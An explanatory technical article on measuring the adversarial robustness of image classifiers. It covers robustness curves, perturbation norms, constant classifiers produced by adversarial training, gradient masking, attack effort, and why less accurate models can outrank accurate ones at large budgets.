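# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of weak classifiers at large perturbation budgets

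## What a robustness curve measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep assigning the correct class when someone alters the input to cause a mistake. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate neural networks misclassify images.

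The usual test of robustness has three steps. An evaluator picks a maximum size of change, attacks every test image within that limit, and reports the share that the classifier still gets right. A robustness curve repeats the measurement at every limit, from zero upward. Its far end, where the attacker may make large changes, is where comparisons become hard to read, above all when one of the models is a weak classifier. That term means a model with poor accuracy on ordinary inputs. (It has nothing to do with the "weak learners" of boosting, a technique that combines many simple models into a strong one.)

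### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that, when added to an input x with correct label y, makes the classifier f output something other than y. The definition assumes that δ is small enough for y to remain the correct label, as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) states. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm, which is a rule that combines the individual changes in δ into a single number.

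The same budget ε permits very different attacks in different norms. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, provides an example. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which comes to 3,072 numbers. Evaluators rescale these from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so 1/255 is one step of brightness. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, the attacker can move twelve values from one end of the range to the other, or change every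 value by about one step.

Most published results use a handful of budgets. The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work and say they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. A year earlier, Risse and colleagues had complained that, to their knowledge, nobody had justified the standard choices. A "large" budget is one well beyond these values.

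### From distances to a curve

Clean accuracy, A(0), is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, A(ε), is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. The gap between the two is wide even for the best models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the leaderboard results for 98 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Clean accuracy in Bunzel's data ranges from about 45% to about 95%, so a comparison between a weak and a strong classifier can arise on an ordinary leaderboard.

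Behind both measures lies a quantity that belongs to each single input. The minimal adversarial distance, d(x), is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on x. If the classifier is already wrong, d(x) is zero. An input survives a budget ε exactly when its distance is greater than ε, which gives

A(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, introduced the curve under that name. Their definition runs over a distribution P of inputs and labels rather than a finite test set:

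r(ε) = P(there is an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ y).

They plot this quantity, the robust error r(ε), which rises with ε. The curves discussed from here on show its complement, the accuracy A(ε) = 1 − r(ε), which starts at A(0) and never rises. On a test set of n inputs, the accuracy curve is a step function that drops by 1/n each time ε reaches another input's distance. Other authors call this plot a "security evaluation curve" or a "robustness–perturbation curve".

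A single benchmark figure is one point on the robustness curve. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and five more reported results at a few. Readers of those seventeen papers could not tell how the models compared at untested budgets.

### Correct predictions and stable predictions

Göpfert and colleagues define a second curve that is easy to confuse with the first. Their margin curve gives the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε changes the prediction at all:

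r′(ε) = P(there is an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)).

The formula no longer includes the correct label y, so a flip from a wrong class to the right one counts against the classifier as much as the reverse. One minus the margin curve is prediction stability, S(ε), the share of inputs whose prediction, right or wrong, the attacker cannot change. At ε = 0 every classifier has a stability of 1, however inaccurate it is, because the inputs are unaltered.

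The literature has not distinguished robust accuracy from stability. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that authors often require the classifier to label the original input correctly before calling a perturbed input adversarial, but that some accept any x′ whose label differs from that of x. The choice hardly matters for an accurate model. Stability exceeds robust accuracy only by the share of inputs that are misclassified and keep the same wrong label under attack. That share is at most 1% for a model with 99% clean accuracy, but can reach 55% for a model with 45% clean accuracy.

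Robust error itself splits into two parts. Consider all the inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within ε. On some of them the classifier was wrong to begin with. The attacker need do nothing there, and because a perturbation of size zero fits every budget, these inputs count as errors at every ε. On the remaining inputs the classifier was right, but some perturbation within ε flips the prediction. No input belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

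1 − A(ε) = [1 − A(0)] + B(ε),

where B(ε) is the share of all inputs that are correct but flippable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two terms the natural error and the boundary error, and built on them TRADES, a training method with one penalty for wrong answers and another for predictions that change nearby. They write the identity for two classes. The counting argument works for any number.

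Rearranging the identity gives A(ε) = A(0) − B(ε). The curve starts at the clean accuracy, A(0), and B(ε) is the accuracy lost to the attack. B(ε) cannot exceed A(0), so a model that starts at 45% can lose at most 45 points, compared with 95 for a model that starts at 95%. Ranking models by points lost therefore tends to favour weak ones.

There is also a ceiling from the side of stability. *Stop Walking in Circles!*, a 2025 paper on faster attacks, defines robust accuracy by two conditions on each image: the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly, and the label stays the same under every perturbation within the radius (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the ℓ∞ norm, but nothing depends on that). The share of images that meet both conditions cannot be larger than the share that meet either one:

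A(ε) ≤ min{A(0), S(ε)}.

Robust accuracy must also be at least A(0) + S(ε) − 1, the smallest possible overlap between two groups of those sizes. Suppose a classifier has 45% clean accuracy and 90% of its predictions are stable at some budget. Its robust accuracy at that budget is then between 35% and 45%. It would be a mistake to read the 90% as robustness, because the model misclassifies 55% of inputs even without an attack.

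### An example with ten test points

Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images and all the distances are known exactly. These are ℓ∞ distances in brightness steps of 1/255, so 8 means 8/255.

| Test point | Prediction | Distance to nearest change of prediction | Minimal adversarial distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | right | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | right | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | right | 12 | 12 |
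| 5 | right | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | right | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | wrong | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | wrong | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | wrong | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | wrong | 30 | 0 |

The last two columns match for the six correctly classified points, because any change to a correct prediction makes it wrong. For the four misclassified points, d is zero, however large a perturbation it would take to change the prediction.

The robustness curve follows from the last column. It starts at 0.6, since six points have a distance above zero. It drops to 0.5 at ε = 2, to 0.4 at 5, to 0.3 at 10, to 0.2 at 12, to 0.1 at 16 and to zero at 20. Stability follows from the second-to-last column. Conditional robust accuracy, the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under attack, is A(ε) divided by A(0).

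| Budget ε (steps of 1/255) | Robust accuracy A(ε) | Stability S(ε) | Conditional robust accuracy A(ε)/A(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

At the benchmark budget of 8, the classifier has a robust accuracy of 0.4, a conditional robust accuracy of 0.67 and a stability of 0.7, and a paper could report any of these as the classifier's "robustness". The robust error of 0.6 decomposes into the four points that were misclassified from the start and the two correctly classified points, 1 and 2, that the attacker can flip. At a budget of 24, the only one of the ten predictions that is still stable is for point 10, which the classifier gets wrong.

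The example also shows that a published attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) computes the rate over all test inputs, so it equals 1 − A(ε), which is 0.6 here at a budget of 8. Counting only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack would give two successes out of six, or 0.33, for the same attack on the same model.

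### What attacks can and cannot establish

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, which in practice rules it out for large models. Evaluators instead run attacks, mostly algorithms that follow the gradient of a loss function towards a misclassification. Cinà and colleagues sort them into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within a given budget ε, so one run yields one point of the curve. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, applies four such attacks in turn. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification and returns its size. From those sizes an evaluator can work out the accuracy at every budget without running the attack again, which is why Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial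 Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, consider this family better suited to measuring robustness. Their own algorithm takes a step towards misclassification inside a ball around the input, then shrinks the ball if the altered input is misclassified and widens it if not. Repeating this brings it close to a nearby decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Cinà and colleagues also turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching over ε, and one of them, APGD, then did about as well as attacks designed for the purpose.

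Every attack, from either family, gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A perturbation that fools the classifier proves that the input is vulnerable at that size, but a failed search does not prove that the input is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. The distance an attack finds is never smaller than the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve.

Attacks can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but the figure fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran one of AutoAttack's four components with 30 random starts instead of one. Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for each input, a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change. That bound is often far below the true value, especially when the developers did not train the model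 for certification.

More searching can only lower a measured curve, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shorten evaluations. If an attack that needs little compute already places a new model's curve below the thoroughly tested curve of an older model, no further attack on the new model can reverse the order, so the evaluator can stop.

Often, though, the two curves cross. Scionis and colleagues measured 30 models trained to resist attacks, 20 of them on CIFAR-10, and found that 17 of those 20 moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget changed. One model leads another by about 70% to 59% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but falls behind it at larger budgets. A crossing is harder to interpret when the two models also differ widely in clean accuracy. If the less accurate model does better at large budgets, its decision boundaries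 may lie farther from the data, or its predictions may barely depend on the input, as with a classifier that gives everything the same label.

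## Why some classifiers keep their accuracy at any budget: constant predictions and failed attacks

With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace any image with a picture of something else, so a robustness curve should normally end at zero. Some curves level off above zero instead. One possible cause is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, so no perturbation can change its prediction. Its true curve is flat, but the robustness is worthless. The other possible cause is an attack that fails to find adversarial perturbations that exist, so the measured curve levels off while the true curve keeps falling.

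### A flat curve that is real

Suppose a classifier gives the label k to every input. If k is the correct label of a test image, the answer stays correct however the attacker alters the image, and the minimal adversarial distance is infinite. If the correct label is anything else, the classifier is wrong from the start and the distance is zero. Therefore

A(ε) = p_k for every ε,

where p_k is the share of test inputs whose correct label is k. Nothing in the argument depends on how the evaluator measures the perturbation, so it holds in every norm. The best constant classifier gives the most common label, and its robust accuracy is the majority-class accuracy. With equally common classes, that is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 1% for a hundred. With two classes split 90/10, it is 90%.

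Other measures overrate a constant classifier even more. An attacker cannot flip any of its predictions, so its stability and conditional robust accuracy are both 100% at every budget, and any score based on either ranks it first.

With ten balanced classes, a constant classifier is easy to spot because its clean accuracy is only 10%, but unbalanced data can hide it. If one patient in ten is ill, a medical screening model that always predicts "healthy" has 90% accuracy at every budget. The collapses described below all happened on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. MNIST is slightly unbalanced. The digit 1 accounts for 1,135 of its 10,000 test images, so the dataset's majority-class accuracy is 11.35%.

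### The grey image

At moderate budgets, a good classifier easily beats a constant one. Beyond a certain budget, no classifier can beat it, as Carlini and colleagues point out in a one-line argument about grey images. The full argument is as follows.

Let every pixel value lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the uniform grey image whose values are all 0.5. Each value of an image x differs from 0.5 by at most 0.5. The ℓ∞ distance from x to g is therefore at most 0.5, and an attacker with that budget can turn any image into g. The classifier must give g some label, say k. That label is wrong for every image whose correct label is not k, so only images of class k can survive the attack:

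A(0.5) ≤ p_k ≤ majority-class accuracy.

Robust accuracy never rises as ε grows, so the limit also applies to every larger budget. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or was trained.

A budget of 0.5 is about sixteen times the usual 8/255. The same grey image sets limits in other norms too. The images farthest from it consist entirely of zeros and ones. Their ℓ2 distance from it is half the square root of the number of values in the image, which is 14 for MNIST and about 27.7 for CIFAR-10.

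These are worst-case figures, and real data can reach the limit at a much smaller budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives a minimal example with two equally likely inputs that have different labels and lie within ε of each other. The best classifier on clean data labels both correctly, but the best robust classifier gives both the same label and gets 50% accuracy. A budget of half the distance between the inputs is enough to cause this, because the attacker can then move either input to the midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them.

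Shaeiri and colleagues also work out a smoother case, in which each of two equally common classes forms a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ. If the centres are a distance D apart, a straight boundary midway between them has robust accuracy

A(ε) = Φ((D − 2ε) / 2σ)

in the ℓ2 norm, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take D = 4σ. Accuracy is 97.7% on clean data, 84.1% at ε = σ and 50% at ε = 2σ, which is half the distance between the centres. At ε = 3σ it is 15.9%, while a constant classifier still has its 50%. The classifier that is best on clean data has become far worse than one that does not use its input at all.

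### How training produces constant classifiers

Adversarial training, the most common way to make a network robust, has produced constant classifiers by accident. At each step, an algorithm attacks the current batch of images within a budget ε, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss on the attacked images. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step exceeds the budget. If ε is so large that no classifier can beat a constant one, a constant classifier is a correct solution to the training problem. However, training has also produced constant classifiers at much smaller budgets.

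*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made this form of training standard, describes the failure in small networks. When trained against PGD, they predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. According to the paper, small networks lack the capacity to represent a boundary that is both accurate and far from the data, so they lose accuracy during adversarial training.

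Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that for linear models a large enough budget has this effect whatever the data. The two-class case shows why. Let the model have weights w, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The model is right when y(w·x) is positive, and its usual training loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does most damage by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers y(w·x). That lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the loss becomes

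log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)).

If all the weights are zero, the loss is log 2 for every input at every budget. Any other weights add a penalty that grows with ε. When pixels lie between 0 and 1, y(w·x) cannot exceed ‖w‖₁, so at ε = 1 the exponent is never negative and the loss cannot fall below log 2. Zero weights are then optimal, and they give every input the same label.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers any number of classes K, and zero weights give a loss of log K. The theorem must hold because, once the attacker can turn every image black, a linear model of the kind they study gives all K classes the same score, so its loss on the black image is exactly log K.

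The proof does not carry over to deep networks, because their loss is not a convex function of the weights, so Liu and colleagues studied these networks experimentally. They followed CIFAR-10 networks through the first 2,000 updates of training and found that with larger budgets the gradients were smaller and the weights stayed near their random starting values. They also describe a way for training to get stuck permanently. In many networks a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and a neuron that outputs zero for every training image is called "dead". Dead neurons are immune to small perturbations, so adversarial training favours them. If every neuron in a layer dies, the later layers receive no information about the image, and the earlier layers receive no gradient from which to learn. Training can then change only which constant the network outputs. Liu and colleagues saw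 this mostly in narrow networks with large ε. A warning sign is a training loss that stays near log K, where K is the number of classes (about 2.303 for ten classes).

Starting with a small budget and raising it gradually can prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks of several widths for a budget of ε = 0.4. The two narrowest failed to train when ε was 0.4 from the beginning, but gave competitive results when ε rose gradually. This qualifies the 2017 explanation, because the narrow networks had enough capacity for a good solution that training at a fixed large budget failed to find.

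Shaeiri and colleagues independently found a similar remedy. On MNIST, adversarial training from random weights did not reduce the loss when ε exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference, and starting from a network trained on clean images did not help. Training worked when they started from a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3. After five more epochs at ε = 0.4, the network had 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% robust accuracy at 0.4 for a model trained only at 0.3. They used the same method on CIFAR-10, starting from a model trained at 8/255. The table shows their results in per cent under a 200-step PGD attack, with a constant classifier added for comparison.

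| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| Trained at 8/255, then at 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| Trained at 8/255, then at 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Constant classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At 32/255, the constant classifier beats the model with 87% clean accuracy and ties with the one at 75%. The highest robust accuracy at that budget is 16%, from a weak classifier with 33% clean accuracy. That classifier is not constant, since no constant classifier gets more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right. But it leads the constant classifier by only six points, and the 16% is an upper bound from a single kind of attack. Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on their CIFAR-10 models, reasoning that the accuracies were already low. A better attack could push the 16% below 10%.

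Collapse still occurred after 2020. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) tried three learning rates for ordinary adversarial training of a small CIFAR-10 network, but its results table lists "collapse" instead of an accuracy. The same network reached 57.9% to 68.8% clean accuracy with the other training methods in the table.

### A flat curve that comes from the attack

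A failed attack can also produce a flat curve, even when the classifier is not constant. PGD uses the gradient of the loss to determine which way to change each pixel. Some classifiers have no useful gradient for PGD to follow, which researchers call gradient masking. This can happen when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of its chosen class to 1, because the gradient can then round to zero. If it does, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the measured accuracy equals the clean accuracy at every budget.

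In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some defences contained operations with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so each gradient was correct for only one random draw. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations, averaged over the randomness and reformulated the long computations. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

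Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One was an ensemble of binary classifiers whose developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. By the grey-image argument, accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10% on ten balanced classes, and Tramèr and colleagues call the reported figure a tell-tale sign of gradient masking. A stronger attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to 5%.

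Even when the gradients are good, the attack can stop too early or take steps of the wrong size. Another of the thirteen defences had 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, against attacks that took ten steps of size ε/10. These steps reach the edge of the permitted region only if every step moves a pixel in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy to zero.

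Shaeiri and colleagues ran into the same problem at a large budget. One of their MNIST models, trained for ε = 0.5, appeared to have 80% accuracy at that budget, although the grey image makes anything above 11.35% impossible. A PGD attack with 1,000 smaller steps lowered the figure to 30%, and a version that used the actual gradient instead of only its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. That is still above the theoretical limit, so even their strongest attack missed some adversarial perturbations. Their model for ε = 0.4, trained with the same procedure, kept its 90% accuracy under the same stronger attacks, but no argument as simple as the grey-image one was available to check that result.

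On MNIST, Liu and colleagues found that an attack without gradients beat the gradient attacks, but they do not discuss this result. The network was trained at a constant budget of 0.4. The PGD attack used in training produced errors on 8.58% of test images, and AutoPGD, a stronger gradient attack, on about 15%. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, produced errors on 19.58%. A gradient attack has more information than a random search and should do at least as well, so this network's gradients were probably misleading. On their CIFAR-10 networks, at 8/255, Square Attack found fewer errors than the gradient attacks, as expected.

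Some evidence suggests that attacks become less reliable as budgets grow. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a method that computes exact minimal distances for small networks, revealing the perturbations that PGD misses. PGD nearly always succeeded when the true distance was far below the budget, and failed much more often as the distance approached the budget. It also failed more often on networks trained for larger budgets, even when the true distance was the same. A comparison that relies on PGD alone may therefore favour models trained at large ε.

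### Attack effort and perturbation budget

The failures above come from too little attack effort, which is easy to confuse with the perturbation budget ε. Effort is how thoroughly the evaluator searches within that budget, for example how many steps, restarts and attack methods they use. Measured robust accuracy depends on both effort and ε, while true robust accuracy depends only on ε.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends separate plots of accuracy against perturbation budget and against the number of attack steps. It treats a defence that fails only after 100 steps as more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. Carlini and colleagues would give such a defence little credit, because they argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They see the plot against steps as a way to check the attack. If the curve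 does not level off, the evaluator needs more steps.

When drawing a robustness curve, an evaluator has to increase the attack's effort along with the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the size of the perturbation and inversely proportional to the step size. An attack with n steps of size α can move a pixel by at most nα, so twenty steps of 2/255 can move it by at most 40/255. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, the robustness curve must be flat from 40/255 onward for any classifier, because the attack cannot use the rest of the budget.

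A curve can flatten before that point if the attack has not finished searching. Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with random noise and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a range of budgets. Accuracy fell steadily up to a budget of about 5 (presumably in units of 1/255) and more slowly after that. Adversarially trained models showed no such bend. Part of the bend may come from the attack, though Chernyak and colleagues present the result as a property of their method. Their figures at 8/255 suggest that 20 steps were too few, since average accuracy over five networks was 52% after 7 steps, 46% after 20 and 41% after 100. Only rerunning the attack with more steps at each budget could settle the question.

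Measured robustness can depend heavily on how many steps an attack runs. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.25. (The "budget" in their title is the number of attack steps.) They measured the share of initially correct images that were still classified correctly after attacks of 10 and 200 steps. Going from 10 to 200 steps lowered this share from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only two points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

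A network's survival rate after the 10-step attack was almost uncorrelated with how much it lost when the attack became longer (rank correlation −0.006). Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the same data, which they call drift. They took the difference between the damage from the 10-step attack and the damage from a single step along the gradient, then divided it by the damage that the gradient at the original image predicts. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. The longer attacks took 41 GPU-hours for the whole set and the short ones about 2, so a quick way to choose which networks need the longer attack is valuable. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 of the networks, choosing by drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, and choosing by survival rate would find 5. Drift can't be used on constant classifiers, because it excludes images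 where the gradient is zero.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that, for ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, plain PGD usually came within one percentage point of the full set of attacks used by RobustBench. Most successful attacks need few steps, though some images take thousands. These results are more reassuring than those of Huang and colleagues, probably because Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose networks rather than ones trained to resist such attacks.

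The 2025 paper also shows that a plot of accuracy against steps can level off because the attack is repeating itself. PGD with a fixed step size often cycles between the same few points at the edge of the permitted region. Once it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same path forever, so the evaluator can stop without changing the result, which saves up to 96% of the computation. But a repeated point proves only that this attack, with this step size and starting point, will never succeed. A smaller step or a different starting point might still work. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether an attack has converged, but a cycling attack will also pass that check.

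### The unbounded-attack check and its exception

The standard check for a failing attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, and say that an attack that never reduces accuracy to zero contains an error. Athalye and colleagues write that with unbounded distortion, "any classifier should have 0% robustness to attack."

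Every classifier except a constant one has zero robust accuracy at an unlimited budget. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is unlimited, because the attacker can turn any image into any other. Suppose the classifier gives label a to some image u and a different label b to some image v. The correct label of a test image x cannot be both a and b, so the attacker can always replace x with whichever of u and v gets a wrong label. A classifier that gives every possible image the same label k has robust accuracy p_k, the share of test images in class k. So if a robust accuracy curve levels off at a value that is neither zero nor the share of a single class, such as 40% on ten balanced classes, the attack has failed.

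*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a normal result. Under 20-step PGD, the accuracy of its proposed model was 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255, and zero at both 64/255 and 255/255, the largest possible budget.

The check has exposed errors in published evaluations. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was a detector of manipulated speech recordings. Its developers had tested it more carefully than most, using three attacks designed specifically against it. But the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which convinced Tramèr and colleagues that something was wrong. They found several mistakes, mainly in how the attack handled the first part of each recording. Once they corrected these, the attack succeeded every time with small distortions.

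Passing the check is weak evidence that the attack is good, because an attack may reduce accuracy to zero at a huge budget and still miss most of the vulnerable images at 8/255. Failing the check is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The others are that one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it, that random sampling finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss, and that a larger budget does not increase success. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that show none of the five signs but whose published robustness was too high. The loss function that guides an attack has one part for the correct class and one for the competing classes. In these defences, the gradient of one part outweighs that of the other and pulls the search in a poor direction.

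A constant classifier shows only two of the five signs. The unbounded attack does not reach 100% success, and a larger budget does not help. The other three signs are absent because every method fails equally. One-step attacks do no better than iterative ones, gradient-free attacks do no better than gradient attacks, and random sampling finds no adversarial examples. An evaluator who sees this pattern should suspect a constant classifier before looking for masked gradients.

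### Tests for a flat curve

The quickest test is to count the distinct labels the model gives the test images before and after the attack. This takes one pass over data the evaluator has already processed. If there is only one label, and the measured accuracy equals that class's share of the test images, the model is probably constant. If there are two or more, the true accuracy curve must reach zero at some budget, so a measured curve that stays above zero is wrong.

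Comparing the raw results at successive budgets can also reveal a failing attack. True robust accuracy never rises with ε, so any rise in the measured accuracy is an error. If 30% of images survive at 16/255 and 35% at 32/255, the attack at 32/255 has missed perturbations that the evaluator already found at 16/255. The evaluator can correct this by counting each success at one budget as a success at all larger budgets, but should check for rises first, because the correction removes this evidence that the attack is unreliable. The comparison cannot identify a constant classifier, because its accuracy never rises.

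The test images themselves provide an upper bound on robustness that needs no gradients. For an image x that the model classifies correctly, find the nearest test image z to which the model gives a different label. Turning x into z is a successful attack, so

d(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖.

The evaluator can usually tighten the bound by blending x and z. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, and ten rounds of halving locate such a point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The bounds for all test images form a curve, and the attack has certainly failed wherever the measured robustness curve lies above it. The test doesn't show how good the attack is if the measured curve lies below. For a constant classifier, no image z has a different label, so the test produces no bound.

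Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different correct label is less than 9, so they reject any claim of a larger median distance as impossible. Their figure uses the correct labels, which works for an accurate model. For a weak classifier, the evaluator has to use the labels the model assigns, since an image of another class may receive the same label as the original image.

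In the ℓ∞ norm, bounds from the test images tend to be loose. Two photographs nearly always differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel, so their distance is close to 1 even when they look similar. Uniform grey is a better target because it is within 0.5 of every image. At a budget of 0.5, only images whose true label matches the model's label for grey can still be classified correctly. The evaluator can find that label by running the model once. If two images within 0.01 of grey receive different labels, the attacker can reach both from any starting image with a budget of 0.51, so robust accuracy at that budget is zero.

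The hardest case to diagnose is a model that gives every test image the same label but gives some image outside the test set a different one. A network with a dead layer can behave this way. The layer's neurons output zero for all the training images, but an unusual input might still activate one of them and change the prediction. The gradient is exactly zero around every ordinary image, so no gradient attack will find such an input. Counting the labels predicted on the test set then suggests a constant classifier, even though the true accuracy curve may fall to zero at some large budget. An evaluator can look for a second label by running the model on noise, uniform colours and images from other collections. If none of these produces one, only a certification method that covers the whole range of pixel values can prove that the model is constant.

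## How a less accurate model overtakes a more accurate one as the budget grows

No model can beat the best constant classifier at a large enough budget. The ranking of ordinary models also changes as the budget grows, often at budgets small enough to appear in benchmarks.

### Crossings and constant leads

Two robustness curves cross if one model has the higher robust accuracy at some budget and the other has it at a larger budget. The crossing budget is the ε at which the order changes. A model has a constant lead if it is ahead at every budget until both curves reach zero, even if the lead shrinks.

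Suppose model 1 has the higher clean accuracy. Since A(ε) = A(0) − B(ε), where B(ε) is the accuracy lost to the attack, model 2 is ahead at budget ε exactly when

B₁(ε) − B₂(ε) > A₁(0) − A₂(0).

The right-hand side is model 1's lead in accuracy before the attack, and the left-hand side is how much more accuracy it has lost than model 2. Model 2 has fewer correct predictions to lose, but that alone only narrows the gap. If the attacker can flip every correct prediction of both models, both have zero accuracy. To overtake model 1, model 2 needs some correct predictions that the attacker cannot flip at a budget where it can flip many of model 1's.

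### Crossings between equally accurate models

Two models' robust accuracy curves can cross even when their clean accuracy is the same. Risse and colleagues draw a small set of points and two boundaries, one smooth and one wavy, that each separate the two classes perfectly. Half the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the other half lie more than 2ε away. All the points lie between ε and 2ε from the wavy boundary. At a budget of ε, the wavy boundary has 100% robust accuracy and the smooth one has 50%. At 2ε, the wavy boundary has 0% and the smooth one still has 50%, so the choice of budget determines which one ranks higher.

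They also prove that the curves can cross at any chosen budgets. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a set of labelled points on a line and a pair of perfectly accurate classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

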